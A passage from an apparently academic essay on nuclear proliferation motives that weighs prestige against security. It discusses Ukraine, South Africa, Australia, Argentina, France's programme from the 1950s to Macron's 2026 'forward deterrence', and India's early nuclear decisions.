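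Sinovets and Budjeryn question whether security is as separate from ideas as Farago assumes. In their study of Ukraine's nuclear debate, they conclude that thinking in terms of deterrence is a product of history and society. General Volodymyr Tolubko, one of the few Ukrainians who openly argued for a deterrent, saw the United States as the threat and wanted to run the deterrent jointly with Russia. The nationalists in the Rada feared Russia, so they disagreed with him about whom the missiles should deter.

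### Ukraine after 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The invasions affect what other governments are likely to conclude from Ukraine's disarmament in 1994, though they do not change the evidence about why it disarmed. Coffey, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that even a small Ukrainian arsenal would probably have prevented both attacks, and that no nuclear-armed state will now disarm willingly.

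The claim about Ukraine assumes that the country had a working deterrent to keep. According to *Inheriting the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of Budjeryn's later book, Ukraine's leaders could have put one together but judged it unwise. They would have had to do so during an economic collapse and without Russian maintenance, and they expected isolation and sanctions.

The damage to the norm may be more serious. If norms depend on powerful states, it matters a great deal that Russia, one of the five recognised nuclear powers, attacked Ukraine, which gave up its weapons to join the treaty. Budjeryn argued in 2014 that Russia had begun to treat its nuclear status as a licence to act with impunity. Other governments could come to see membership of the treaty as a sign of weakness. Most of the experts cited in *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the American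 diplomats' association AFSA, think the harm to the treaty will depend on how the war ends.

Ukraine has stayed in the NPT, although it prepared a legal basis for leaving when it joined. In its accession law, it declared that it would treat the use of force against its territory as a threat to its supreme interests, in wording copied from the treaty's exit clause. Its citizens are now much keener on nuclear weapons. In the Kyiv institute's December 2024 poll, 73 per cent favoured restoring them. A year later, Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainians' trust in NATO membership as security guarantee drops, poll shows* reported that 31.1 per cent considered the country's own nuclear weapons the best safeguard, while 19.4 per cent chose joining NATO.

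But in the 2024 poll, support for restoring the weapons fell to 46 per cent, with 44 per cent opposed, if it meant the loss of Western support and the end of sanctions on Russia. Many of these respondents, then, objected to the bomb because of consequences comparable to the economic pressure of the 1990s, and not because they believed that respectable states do without it.

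## How to tell a prestige motive from its rivals

Leaders' public statements may not reveal why they want the bomb. A leader who says that it will make the country great may be trying to win support for a weapon that the generals want for defence, and one who talks about enemies may be justifying a project that is mostly for show. Sagan points out that people who decided to build a bomb have an interest in saying afterwards that it served the nation. The political scientist Etel Solingen adds in *Author's Response* that security sounds more legitimate than a government's wish to stay in power, so the available evidence tends to favour security explanations.

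Private records are better evidence of motive than speeches, but they aren't conclusive, so it is safer to look at what governments did. In March 1968 Philip Baxter, the head of Australia's Atomic Energy Commission, warned a closed meeting of officials about the Chinese nuclear threat. He may well have meant it, but Hymans (2000) reports in *Isotopes and Identity* that Baxter had been trying to get a stockpile of weapons-grade plutonium since the 1950s, years before China tested a bomb.

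### Five tests

Comparing dates can rule out a particular threat as the cause of a weapons programme if the programme was already under way when the threat appeared, as Sagan does with the Suez crisis and the French bomb. This doesn't rule out fear in general, because a bomb takes years to build and a cautious government might start early. Even when a programme starts just after a threat appears, security may not be the motive. In the domestic politics model, scientists and officers use a foreign scare to get money for something they already wanted, so the dates would match there too.

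Another test is whether the leaders consulted their armed forces. A government that expects to use or threaten to use a weapon has to know what its aircraft can carry and what they would target. Before the 1974 test, according to Sagan, Indira Gandhi's government did not ask India's military how a bomb would affect its war plans. This suggests that nobody had thought hard about defence, but it doesn't show what the motive was instead. The leaders may have excluded the generals for secrecy, or believed that any bomb would frighten an enemy.

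We should also expect a government that wants prestige to spend on what foreigners can see, such as a nuclear test or a missile on parade, before it spends on what makes an arsenal usable. The less visible requirements include a delivery system with enough range and the ability to hit back hard after a nuclear attack, both of which Australia's Department of External Affairs listed in 1968. Checking for this order of spending comes closest to detecting a prestige motive directly, but a frightened government also has a reason to hold a public test, because a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it.

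Another test is whether equally threatened states also built the bomb. Sagan names seven European countries that didn't, most of them in at least as much danger from the Soviet Union as France was. Solingen's examples of insecure states that abstained without an outside security guarantee include Vietnam, Egypt and Jordan, though Jordan could hardly have built a bomb anyway. Such comparisons show that a threat alone is not enough to make a state build a bomb, but it may still be necessary, since France might not have built one without the Soviet threat. The comparisons also count against prestige as an explanation, unless the states that abstained cared less about their rank.

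Finally, a state that gives up its programme when an ally offers protection or hardware was probably looking for safety, while one that still insists on its own bomb may want something an ally can't supply. But the state has to believe the offer, and it may stop only because the ally threatened to cut off aid. Solingen notes that American or Soviet commitments did not stop North Korea, Pakistan, Iraq, France or Britain, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without a superpower's guarantee.

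Apart from the one about visible features, these tests mostly measure how well security explains a decision. If security explains it poorly, prestige is only one of the remaining possible explanations.

### Motives that resemble prestige

Several motives could lead a government to build a bomb that it doesn't need for defence. They differ in whose opinion the government cares about and in what it might accept instead of a bomb.

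| Motive | Whose opinion matters | What might replace the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Other governments, as a group | Another achievement that the group admires |
| Independence | Nobody's | Other ways to act without an ally's consent |
| Popularity at home | Voters, or rivals for power | Another success before the next election |
| Professional standing | Fellow scientists and those who fund them | Other research that is as exciting and well paid |
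| National pride | The leader's own | Possibly nothing |

Independence is hard to separate from prestige as a motive, because other governments often admire a state that can act alone. One test is whether a state's leaders would still want the bomb if nobody else knew about it.

### South Africa's bomb came before its strategy

The start of the programme doesn't fit de Klerk's explanation that it was a response to Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops in Angola. The Cubans intervened in October 1975, but according to Sagan, South Africa's Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research on nuclear explosives in 1971, with the minister of mines' authorization. In May 1974 it secretly tested a scale model without nuclear material. Later that year Prime Minister John Vorster approved a small number of devices and a secret test site in the Kalahari desert.

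South African scientists say they first meant the devices for peaceful explosions, and Sagan finds this convincing. The nuclear and mining industries championed the work because they hoped to use the explosions in mining and to raise their standing among scientists abroad. The esteem they wanted was for their profession more than for the state.

Senior officials in South Africa's nuclear programme said that nobody consulted the military about the design. The first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. Armscor, the military's engineering organisation, took over in 1978, and the device needed a redesign to meet Armscor's safety and reliability standards. Sagan thinks South Africa devised its strategy of revealing the bomb in a crisis only after building the weapons for other reasons. The strategy was odd because a nuclear test during a Soviet-backed invasion might have made American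 help less likely and risked a Soviet nuclear attack.

Security explains the later stages of South Africa's nuclear programme better than its beginning. By 1978 there were Cuban troops in Angola, and a government that wanted nuclear explosives only for mining had no need to give the work to Armscor, the state arms company. A country's motive can change between the first research and the finished weapon, so the tests should apply to each decision separately.

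The motive for ending the programme is also ambiguous. In September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs. The government took them apart before international inspectors could come, and burned the design documents and the records of its decisions. Sagan takes this as a sign that the government feared leaving nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, or losing them to white extremists. But the danger from abroad had already fallen, because a 1988 agreement had granted independence to neighbouring Namibia.

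### How rulers stay in power

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, offered a more general theory of domestic motives, which the later book *Nuclear Logics* develops. The theory is based on how rulers keep power. Rulers who rely on economic growth through trade and foreign investment have a reason to avoid a bomb, because it would threaten their access to markets, capital and technology. Others rely on self-sufficiency, state and military enterprises, and nationalism. They have less to lose from isolation, and can use a nuclear programme to outdo their political rivals.

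Solingen uses this to explain why nuclear ambitions since the late 1960s have gone further in the Middle East than in most of East Asia. Taiwan's leaders, for example, faced a China that had threatened to invade and had tested a bomb in 1964, and they doubted American protection. Yet they readily gave in when Washington told them to stop their nuclear work. Solingen argues that they did so because the ruling party, the Kuomintang, depended on exports and foreign capital for prosperity and stability at home.

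Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also had American protection, which could explain why they did not build nuclear weapons. Solingen accepts that these cases fit the alliance explanation easily, and that Japan had so many reasons to abstain that no single one explains its choice. But Japan made its most important nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when the alliance was at its weakest and American officials had hinted that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb. Solingen also argues that these governments chose the alliance because it suited their plans for growth. This makes the alliance and growth explanations very hard to separate.

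If Solingen is right, boasts about national greatness may be better evidence of a ruler's needs at home than of the country's standing abroad. A nationalist government can win support with a bomb even if foreigners are unimpressed.

### Fear and pride together

Hymans doubts that leaders can calculate the benefits and drawbacks of going nuclear. In India in 1965, the political scientist Stephen Cohen listed thirty-four arguments that members of the elite were making about the bomb. Many of them cancelled each other out. Some people argued that the bomb would deter an attack, others that it would invite one. They also disagreed about whether it was cheap or expensive, and whether India would gain prestige by building it or by abstaining. Hymans concludes that leaders rely instead on their idea of the nation.

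Two parts of that idea matter: whether the leader sees the nation as naturally at odds with an outside enemy, and whether the leader sees it as at least that enemy's equal. Hymans calls a leader who holds both views an oppositional nationalist.

The first belief produces fear. Hymans thinks nuclear weapons are useful only against a threat to a nation's existence, and that such threats are rare, but a leader who fears and hates an enemy will often see one anyway. The second belief produces pride, and with it confidence that the nation can face the enemy alone. A leader who feels both fear and pride wants the bomb for self-expression as well as protection. Hymans compares such leaders to ethnic groups in conflict, which look for symbols of power that calm their dread for a while, even if the symbols have little practical use.

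A state that is afraid but not proud looks for protectors. Pride alone may lead a state to develop advanced civilian technology and speak forcefully in disarmament talks, but not to build a bomb.

Oppositional nationalism is different from wanting prestige in O'Neill's sense. An oppositional nationalist cares about one enemy and doesn't need admirers. A government that wants esteem might accept another honour from the same audience instead of the bomb, such as a seat on an important council, but an oppositional nationalist would probably refuse, and might find an ally's protection humiliating. Both could want a public test, so a test alone can't distinguish them. A secret bomb would be better evidence of oppositional nationalism, because it might comfort a frightened and proud leader without impressing anyone else.

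### Measuring a leader's idea of the nation

Hymans first planned to measure national identity from school history books, but the plan failed because leaders of the same country turned out to have very different ideas of their nation (Hymans 2021, *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*). He instead scored the leaders' major speeches on how much solidarity they expressed with the main outside group and how high they placed their own nation in relation to it.

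The cases were France and India, which have the bomb, and Argentina and Australia, which don't. In France, up to the mid-1950s, politicians for and against the bomb feared Germany about equally, but the supporters were more confident that France could stand up to Germany alone. Hymans also classes the Indian leaders who chose the bomb as oppositional nationalists.

### Australia

Robert Menzies, Australia's prime minister from 1949 to 1966, feared Asian communism and thought his country too weak to resist it alone. In 1950 he agreed to let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia, without consulting the cabinet or asking for anything in return. Hymans thinks he did this to bind Britain to Australia's defence. The cabinet later rejected a proposal to acquire tactical nuclear weapons.

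On 6 June 1961 Australia's chiefs of staff reported that China might test a bomb by the end of the year. A week later Robert Menzies's cabinet decided to ask Britain to recognise an obligation to provide Australia with a nuclear capability "if ever necessary". By 1963 officials thought the Chinese bomb was further off, and Australia signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty without asking for any such promise. The timing supports the security model, at least for Menzies.

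John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, also feared China but had much more confidence in Australia. As a senator in 1957, he had argued that relying solely on American or British bombs meant trusting those countries too much. His government had officials estimate the cost of two programmes. A reactor that could produce plutonium for 30 bombs a year would cost 144 million Australian dollars, and enriching enough uranium for at least ten hydrogen bombs a year would cost 184 million. Gorton resisted the NPT, and in 1970 Australia signed it without ratifying. The effort collapsed soon afterwards, when politicians who shared his pride but not his fear of China came to power. Australia later became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons.

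Jim Walsh, whose work Broderick (2017) endorses, found instead that Australia wanted weapons under purely national control between 1956 and 1963. Hymans replies that the 1961 request was still for a kind of guarantee, a last-minute transfer of weapons in a major war. That differs little from national control, because Australia would have had its own bombs when it needed them.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives Gorton's nationalism a role but also points to China's 1964 test, Britain's withdrawal from Asia and the American defeat in Vietnam. Hymans's best answer is that officials facing the same dangers disagreed. In 1968 the Department of External Affairs still thought Australia could not defend itself against nuclear attack, while Baxter insisted it could build a credible deterrent. Leah (2010), in *Three visions of the bomb*, objects that Hymans divides the history too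 neatly into phases, because several ideas of the bomb competed throughout.

Australia is also a poor test of the theory, because Hymans used it to build the theory. In his first version, fear and hatred of an enemy were enough. But every prime minister from Menzies to William McMahon feared Asian communism, and only Gorton pushed hard for a bomb, so Hymans added pride. Even then, McMahon's speeches scored close to Gorton's, although McMahon tried to stop the programme. Hymans sets that score aside because of a broader study of McMahon, and warns that speeches are only one indicator. He may be right, but this approach lets a researcher adjust the measurement after learning the outcome.

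### Argentina

Argentina is a better test. Hymans went there expecting to confirm that the military government of 1976–83 had wanted the bomb. A senior nuclear official then showed him a box of secret papers, including minutes of high-level meetings, budgets and blueprints, which convinced him that the government had not wanted it.

Hymans (2009), in *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, attributes Argentina's nuclear policy to a "sportsmanlike" nationalism, proud but without a hated enemy. Argentina's leaders wanted their own nuclear technology and resented the NPT, but considered a bomb strategically absurd. Foreign pressure mainly made them keener to acquire the technologies that the United States wanted to deny them. *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* also reports that Argentina had enrichment and reprocessing plants outside international inspection but never made the political decision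 to build weapons. If these accounts are right, national pride can lead a country to develop advanced nuclear technology without building a bomb.

*Argentina and the Bomb*, a letter published in 2000, disputes a similar claim by the Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales. It accepts that no government decree ordered a bomb, but argues that this does not rule out a weapons programme. Hymans relied on more than the absence of a decree, and cites later research that supports his conclusion.

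### Can speeches reveal what leaders feel?

Hymans's method depends on public speeches, so it again requires judging motives from words, which is difficult. A leader who wants a bomb for other reasons may describe an enemy in frightening terms to win support for the bomb. Speeches from before the leader took up the nuclear question would be better evidence.

The theory also concerns what leaders want, and Hymans acknowledges that it needs to take more account of the organisations that do the work. He writes that leaders who choose the bomb tend not to drift into the decision, but South Africa's leaders appear to have done so. The research there began under a minister of mines, and the government approved explosive devices before it had a military plan for them.

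## France: the bomb and national grandeur

Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader who governed France again from 1958 to 1969, used the word *grandeur* for the standing he thought the country needed to be itself. Besides admiration, this meant having a role in the world well beyond Europe and making its own decisions about war. In memoirs that Sagan quotes, de Gaulle recalls telling President Eisenhower in 1959 that a France with no global role would fall short of what it ought to be, above all in the opinion of its own people. He said that its defence and foreign policy could be independent only if it had atomic weapons.

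Grandeur is therefore broader than prestige in O'Neill's sense. It includes independence, which a government might want even if nobody abroad noticed, and pride, which was meant for the French themselves. Evidence that de Gaulle wanted grandeur does not always show that he wanted to impress other governments.

### From secret research to bombers on alert

Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France, not de Gaulle, started the weapons programme in December 1954, with secret research inside the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which France had set up in 1945. In May 1955 the defence ministry authorised a transfer of money to the CEA for a prototype bomb.

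The Suez crisis came the next year, when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal and France and Britain sent troops to take it back. They withdrew after the United States put economic pressure on them and the Soviet Union made a nuclear threat.

In April 1957 the government signed a contract with the aircraft maker Dassault for a prototype of the Mirage IV, the bomber that would carry the weapon. On 11 April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered a nuclear test. De Gaulle returned to power less than two months later, during a crisis over Algeria's war of independence, and made the test a priority. France exploded its first device at Reggane, in the Algerian desert, in February 1960. The first Mirage IVs went on alert on 1 October 1964.

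### The case for prestige

Defenders of the security model often treat Suez as the turning point, because it showed French leaders that Moscow could threaten them and Washington could overrule them. Sagan points out that the decisions of 1954 and 1955 came before Suez. Britain had tested a bomb four years before the crisis and still had to withdraw, so it is unclear why French leaders would think one would have saved them. Suez may still have hardened their resolve, since both the aircraft contract and the test order came later. They could also have concluded that France depended too much on the United States, even if a bomb would not have helped in Egypt.

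Sagan's other main argument rests on the seven European countries that did not build nuclear weapons despite the Soviet threat. He sees no reason for them to have trusted American protection more than France did, since the United States had fought for France in the Second World War and against some of them. The comparison with France works better for Italy than for West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, or for Belgium and Norway, which had much smaller economies.

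In Sagan's view, France differed from these neighbours because it had fallen further. It finished the war among the victors, but with far less power and standing than before. Its governments first tried to recover the country's rank by holding on to the empire, then looked for another source of grandeur as the colonies broke away. The stated purpose of a five-year plan of 1951 was already to ensure that France would "still be an important country" in ten years.

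De Gaulle also seemed relaxed about the Soviet threat. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when France had no usable nuclear force, he was confident that the Soviet Union would not risk attacking Western Europe. When a military strategist sent him a book on French nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

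### The case for security

In *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Jean-Marc Vigilant, a French air force general, argues that the German conquest of France in a few weeks of 1940 taught French leaders that alliances do not guarantee survival. The United States then kept France out of its wartime bomb project, although it let Britain in. Hymans found that French politicians still feared Germany in the mid-1950s, which also suggests a security motive older than Suez.

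By the late 1950s French leaders also had reason to doubt American protection, because the Soviet Union was gaining the ability to strike the United States. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk the devastation of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. His concern about future presidents helps explain his calm over Berlin and Cuba, since he could trust the current president to deter an attack and still want insurance in case a later president did not.

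De Gaulle therefore gave Eisenhower both a security reason and a grandeur reason in the same year. Neither is conclusive, because the security argument was the hardest for an American president to dismiss, and the words about world responsibility come from memoirs de Gaulle published more than ten years later.

Vigilant reports that France also asked the United States for information about its nuclear plans, a joint say over the use of American weapons on French soil, and help with missiles and warheads. President Kennedy refused in 1961. The request suggests that de Gaulle might have accepted less than full independence in return for equal treatment, although he later turned down American Polaris missiles.

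### What the archives show

In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe tested the security explanation against the weapons France built between 1956 and 1974. They used French, British, American and Soviet records, 1,300 pages of interviews with people who worked on the programme, and their own technical analysis. They reasoned that if strategy had driven the programme, French leaders would have set their goals first, believed the weapons could meet those goals, and explained in a doctrine how the weapons would do so. They found that French leaders did none of these things.

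France chose its weapons before it had a strategy for them. It started with aircraft because it could not yet build long-range missiles. General Philippe Maurin, a former head of the air force, later said there was no concept of nuclear defence when Dassault got its contract in 1957. In November 1961, after the government had ordered 50 bombers, General André Puget told the prime minister that none of the chiefs of staff had done "operational studies of any value" on which weapons France needed. In 1963 the government decided on shorter-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield, but it did not settle the doctrine for using them until 1972.

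Some officials doubted that the bomb would make France safer. On 27 July 1959 Francis Perrin, the CEA's high commissioner, sent de Gaulle a top-secret warning that a few atomic weapons could produce "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". Perrin wrote that France could not use them in a minor war, citing Britain at Suez, and that using them first in a major war would be national suicide, because a few tens of hydrogen bombs could wipe France out. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, Perrin expected little benefit beyond diplomatic prestige.

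The Mirage IV could not do what de Gaulle's speeches implied. In April 1959 the air force was planning for a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 Soviet cities. It assumed France would have to destroy two of them, which would take about 40 bombers. If France attacked alone, it would need at least 316 to get through Soviet defences. Even the plan for 40 depended on a large, long-range version of the aircraft. That August the armies minister, Pierre Guillaumat, cancelled this version, which was costly and risky to develop and might have needed American engines. France built a smaller one instead and bought 12 American tanker aircraft to refuel it in flight.

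Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that the smaller aircraft could not reach Moscow even on a one-way flight. The route from the base at Cambrai, by way of Denmark and Finland, was about 1,650 miles. Refuelling added only about 300 miles, which left 1,350 to cover on one full load of fuel. That load was about 15,000 litres, and the aircraft burned about 17.5 litres a mile if it flew half the distance at supersonic speed:

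15,000 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 860 miles

At their lower figure of 12 litres a mile, for a subsonic flight, the range would be 1,250 miles, still too short. A 1961 French air force map did show Moscow within reach, but only on a one-way flight. Other cities on the list, such as Riga and Kaliningrad, were much closer. Within a year of entering service, however, the bombers had to start flying low to avoid Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, and this halved their range.

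France later added 18 missiles in silos on the Albion plateau in the south-east. De Gaulle had said that French weapons should defend the country against attack from any direction, a policy known as *tous azimuts*. Sagan reads the policy as a symbol of grandeur, since France did not face threats from every direction. The missiles could not have carried out the policy, because their guidance system limited them to targets within 60 degrees either side of a fixed direction, and they could be fired only towards the Soviet Union.

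The force was also much less destructive than de Gaulle wanted. He told his minister Alain Peyrefitte that France could be certain of deterring an attack only if it could kill as many Russians as there were French people, or about 48 million. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that an early bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a Soviet city. At the higher figure, all 40 bombs would have killed about 5 million.

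A Soviet leader might still have thought that conquering France was not worth the loss of a single city. General Pierre Gallois, a leading French strategist, held that even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attack. But he also thought that the force had to be able to survive a surprise attack, and British intelligence doubted in 1972 that it could. France had no system to warn it of incoming missiles, and a Soviet strike would probably have destroyed all 18 silos. Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that France had no credible deterrent of its own until 1974 at the earliest, when a third missile submarine allowed it to keep one at sea at all times.

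The claim that the programme had no strategy is slightly overstated. The air force's 1959 plan was a strategy of sorts. It specified targets and a number of aircraft, and France built 40 bombs. But the plan was for fighting alongside the Americans, and de Gaulle told the public the force had a different purpose.

### Why build a weak deterrent?

A weak deterrent doesn't prove that its builders wanted prestige. Governments acting out of fear also end up with poor weapons, and France was attempting a difficult project with little outside help.

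Still, the weaknesses make more sense if the bomb was partly for show, because having bombers would then matter more than their range. The NPT later recognised France as a nuclear-weapon state because of its 1960 test, and set no condition about delivery. But if French leaders wanted to impress specialists abroad, they mostly failed. American commentators joked that the Mirage was well named. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1962 that the planned force could only be a danger to everyone, including the French. By 1988 he was calling it a remarkable achievement, comparable by 1969 to the British force. The bomb may eventually have brought France prestige, but largely after the decisions that prestige is supposed to explain.

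Pelopidas and Philippe put more weight on the officials and companies that ran the programme. Dassault wrongly told the prime minister that the Mirage could reach Moscow. De Gaulle thought two of the three branches of the nuclear force unnecessary, but France built all three. In 1966 he discovered that officials had misled him about whether the weapons needed enriched uranium. The plant that produced it cost three times its original budget. Peyrefitte later wrote that France had decided to build the bomb "under administrative hypnosis". This account fits the domestic politics model well, especially in the 1950s, when prime ministers rarely lasted a year and the CEA provided the continuity. The model is less able to explain why de Gaulle, a strong president who could have cut the programme, made it a priority.

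The bomb may also have been meant to draw the United States into a war, a strategy political scientists call a catalytic posture. If the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe and the Americans hesitated, France would fire its few weapons at Soviet cities. The war would then be nuclear, and the United States would find it very hard to stay out. In May 1962 Hervé Alphand, the French ambassador in Washington, wrote to the foreign minister that the French force was mostly meant to trigger the American one without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle, who described the force to Peyrefitte as "the starter", told his chief military adviser a year later that a French strike might bring in the only really effective defence of Europe.

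This is a security motive, and it makes a small, vulnerable force look less foolish. The remarks also count against the idea that French leaders cared only about rank, because the leaders made them in private to people they had no need to impress. But the remarks date from 1962 and 1963, after France had tested its bomb and ordered the aircraft, so they are better evidence of how leaders hoped to use the force than of why they had decided to build it.

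No single motive accounts for the whole programme. Officials and engineers did much to start it, and their momentum explains many of its odd technical choices. De Gaulle's wish for grandeur best explains why he put so much money and authority behind a force that his own experts criticised. Fear of being abandoned by the United States was also real, but that fear alone would have been a reason to build a more effective force.

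### French doctrine in 2026

France has since acquired a deterrent that is much harder to dismiss. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, reports that at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles is always at sea and that the missiles have a range of about 10,000 km. Rafale aircraft carry the rest of France's nuclear weapons. France cut its arsenal to under 300 warheads in 2008, half its Cold War peak. It aims to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on any state that attacks its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves undefined, and does not try to match other countries' arsenals.

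In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced the biggest change to French nuclear policy in decades (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls this the first increase since 1992. Macron also introduced "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*), under which allies can join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark had agreed to take part. By late October there were ten partners, according to EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026).

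The idea that France's vital interests extend beyond its borders is not new. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, traces it to a defence white paper of 1972, but notes that attempts to discuss it with European partners after the Cold War often achieved little. This time the cooperation soon became visible:

- In July a nuclear-capable Rafale stayed temporarily at Nörvenich air base near Cologne, as Höller (2026) reports in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*.
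- In October British fighters joined a simulated French nuclear strike. An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg's *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) called this a revolution for a force that had operated in complete autonomy since the 1960s.
- In November France held its first nuclear-deterrence exercise with Sweden, without actual nuclear weapons, according to Ruitenberg's *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (2026).

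Macron said that the French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons and what counted as a vital interest, and that allies would get no guarantee in the strict sense. He argued that a rigid promise would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make France more predictable to its enemies.

Analysts disagree more about what the plan depends on than about whether it is useful. Marcuz (2026), in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, presents it as a supplement to American protection, not a substitute. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) goes further and argues that it can succeed only if NATO's nuclear arrangements continue. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns that poor coordination could send Russia mixed signals, cause friction over bases and make allies more anxious about the American umbrella.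 *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026), by Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, suggests that French politics is another risk. Its subtitle describes an attempt to build a European deterrent faster than French politics can tear it down.

Opponents of nuclear weapons object to the whole policy. Jean-Marie Collin, of the French branch of the disarmament campaign ICAN, told L'Humanité (2026) that Macron was helping to destroy the NPT. Macron answers that Europeans who feel safer will be less tempted to build their own bombs. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) also lists preventing proliferation among the plan's aims, and describes the plan as an update of de Gaulle's policy.

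### Has security taken over from grandeur?

Security explains the decisions of 2026 better than it explains those of the 1950s. Macron cited Russia's war in Ukraine, better missile defences, growing arsenals in Asia and an American strategy that expects Europeans to do more for their own defence. Britain and France had already agreed in July 2025 to cooperate more closely on their arsenals, for similar reasons, according to CNA's *British jets join French nuclear exercise for first time, France says* (2026). The partners' behaviour is stronger evidence than Macron's speech, because Poland and Sweden have little reason to join nuclear exercises just to raise France's rank.

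The language of grandeur has survived, though. Macron called the submarine base a cathedral of French sovereignty and the nuclear force an expression of French genius. The policy also gives France a position no other European Union member can have, since France has been the bloc's only nuclear power since Britain left. If the policy discourages proliferation in Europe, it will help France remain the only one. None of this shows that Macron chose the policy for status, because a president motivated only by fear of Russia could have made the same decisions and used the same words to sell them.

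The 1990s are a better test, because the Soviet threat had gone and France kept the bomb anyway. It gave up its land-based missiles and, in 1996, nuclear testing. Sagan thinks it was so reluctant to stop testing partly because its leaders saw the tests as symbols of great-power status. But a smaller arsenal also protected France in case the threat returned, and keeping it has looked prudent since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. France also had jobs to protect. In *Time for Strategic Clarity*, an interview published by her ministry, the defence minister Catherine Vautrin counts 700 core companies and nearly 2,000 other firms that contribute to the deterrent.

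Independence has changed less than any other part of French grandeur. De Gaulle's government asked the United States for a joint say over the American nuclear weapons on French soil, and Kennedy refused. France now refuses its partners a say over French weapons. They are left to ask, much as de Gaulle asked Eisenhower, whether a future French president would risk Paris to keep Warsaw or Stockholm free.

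## India: the bomb and the demand for equal recognition

India had been independent only since 1947 and had no lost rank to recover, whereas de Gaulle had wanted to regain France's. Indian politicians complained that other governments had decided how countries ranked without India's involvement. Many Indians regarded the NPT's division between five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else as both an insult and a danger.

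A government that resents such a division may want to be treated as an equal, or it may want to rank above others. The two wishes are easy to confuse, because a state that demands equality with five great powers is also asking to stand above all other states, but different outcomes would satisfy them. A government that objects to inequality should be as content to see the five disarm as to join them, and should not mind who joins next, whereas one that wants rank will want to keep others out once it has joined, because its rank depends on the group staying small.

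### Nuclear science as a sign of modernity

The physicist Homi Bhabha founded India's main nuclear research institute in 1944, three years before independence. Frey (2004), in *Elite Perception and Biased Strategic Policy Making*, argues that Bhabha could not expect leaders with so many urgent problems to spend much on physics alone. He therefore presented nuclear research as leading the way to a modern, self-reliant India. This suited Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, who valued large technical projects as proof of progress and took little interest in the details.

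In 1955 the delegates to the first United Nations conference on atomic energy chose Bhabha as its president. They wanted someone both Cold War blocs could accept, so the choice was a success for Nehru's policy of non-alignment with either bloc. The Indian press celebrated it as the world's recognition of Indian science. India gained little prestige in O'Neill's sense, because the delegates had not chosen Bhabha for India's achievements, but Indian readers had reason to believe otherwise.

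Nehru campaigned for disarmament and said that India would never build nuclear weapons. Yet Frey reports that whenever Nehru had to choose between the best design for generating electricity and one that could also serve a weapons programme, he chose the second. In the 1950s India committed to separating plutonium, whose only existing uses were military. India made this choice before the 1962 war with China and the Chinese test of 1964, so neither can explain it. Nehru may still have been taking precautions. Pakistan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament later quoted him as saying that every country would have to use the latest scientific devices for its protection.

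### China's test and a ten-year delay

Sagan finds that India neither rushed to build a bomb nor searched hard for an ally's nuclear protection. He would expect one or the other if India had been responding mainly to China. American intelligence estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon within four or five years, but India took eleven.

Indian officials spent much of that time arguing about whether to build a bomb. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who succeeded Nehru, opposed it partly because of its estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million. Bhabha said that India could have one in 18 months, and 50 for less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Shastri compromised on a secret project that would let India set off a "peaceful" explosion within six months of deciding to. Bhabha died in 1966, and his successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped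 the project.

Whether India sought protection is more disputed. Sagan reports that its officials rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases and publicly doubted that any guarantee could be trusted. But Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told parliament in 1998 that India had asked for guarantees in the 1960s and that the countries it approached had been unable to give them (speech reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *India Nuclear Tests, 11 & 13 May*, 1998).

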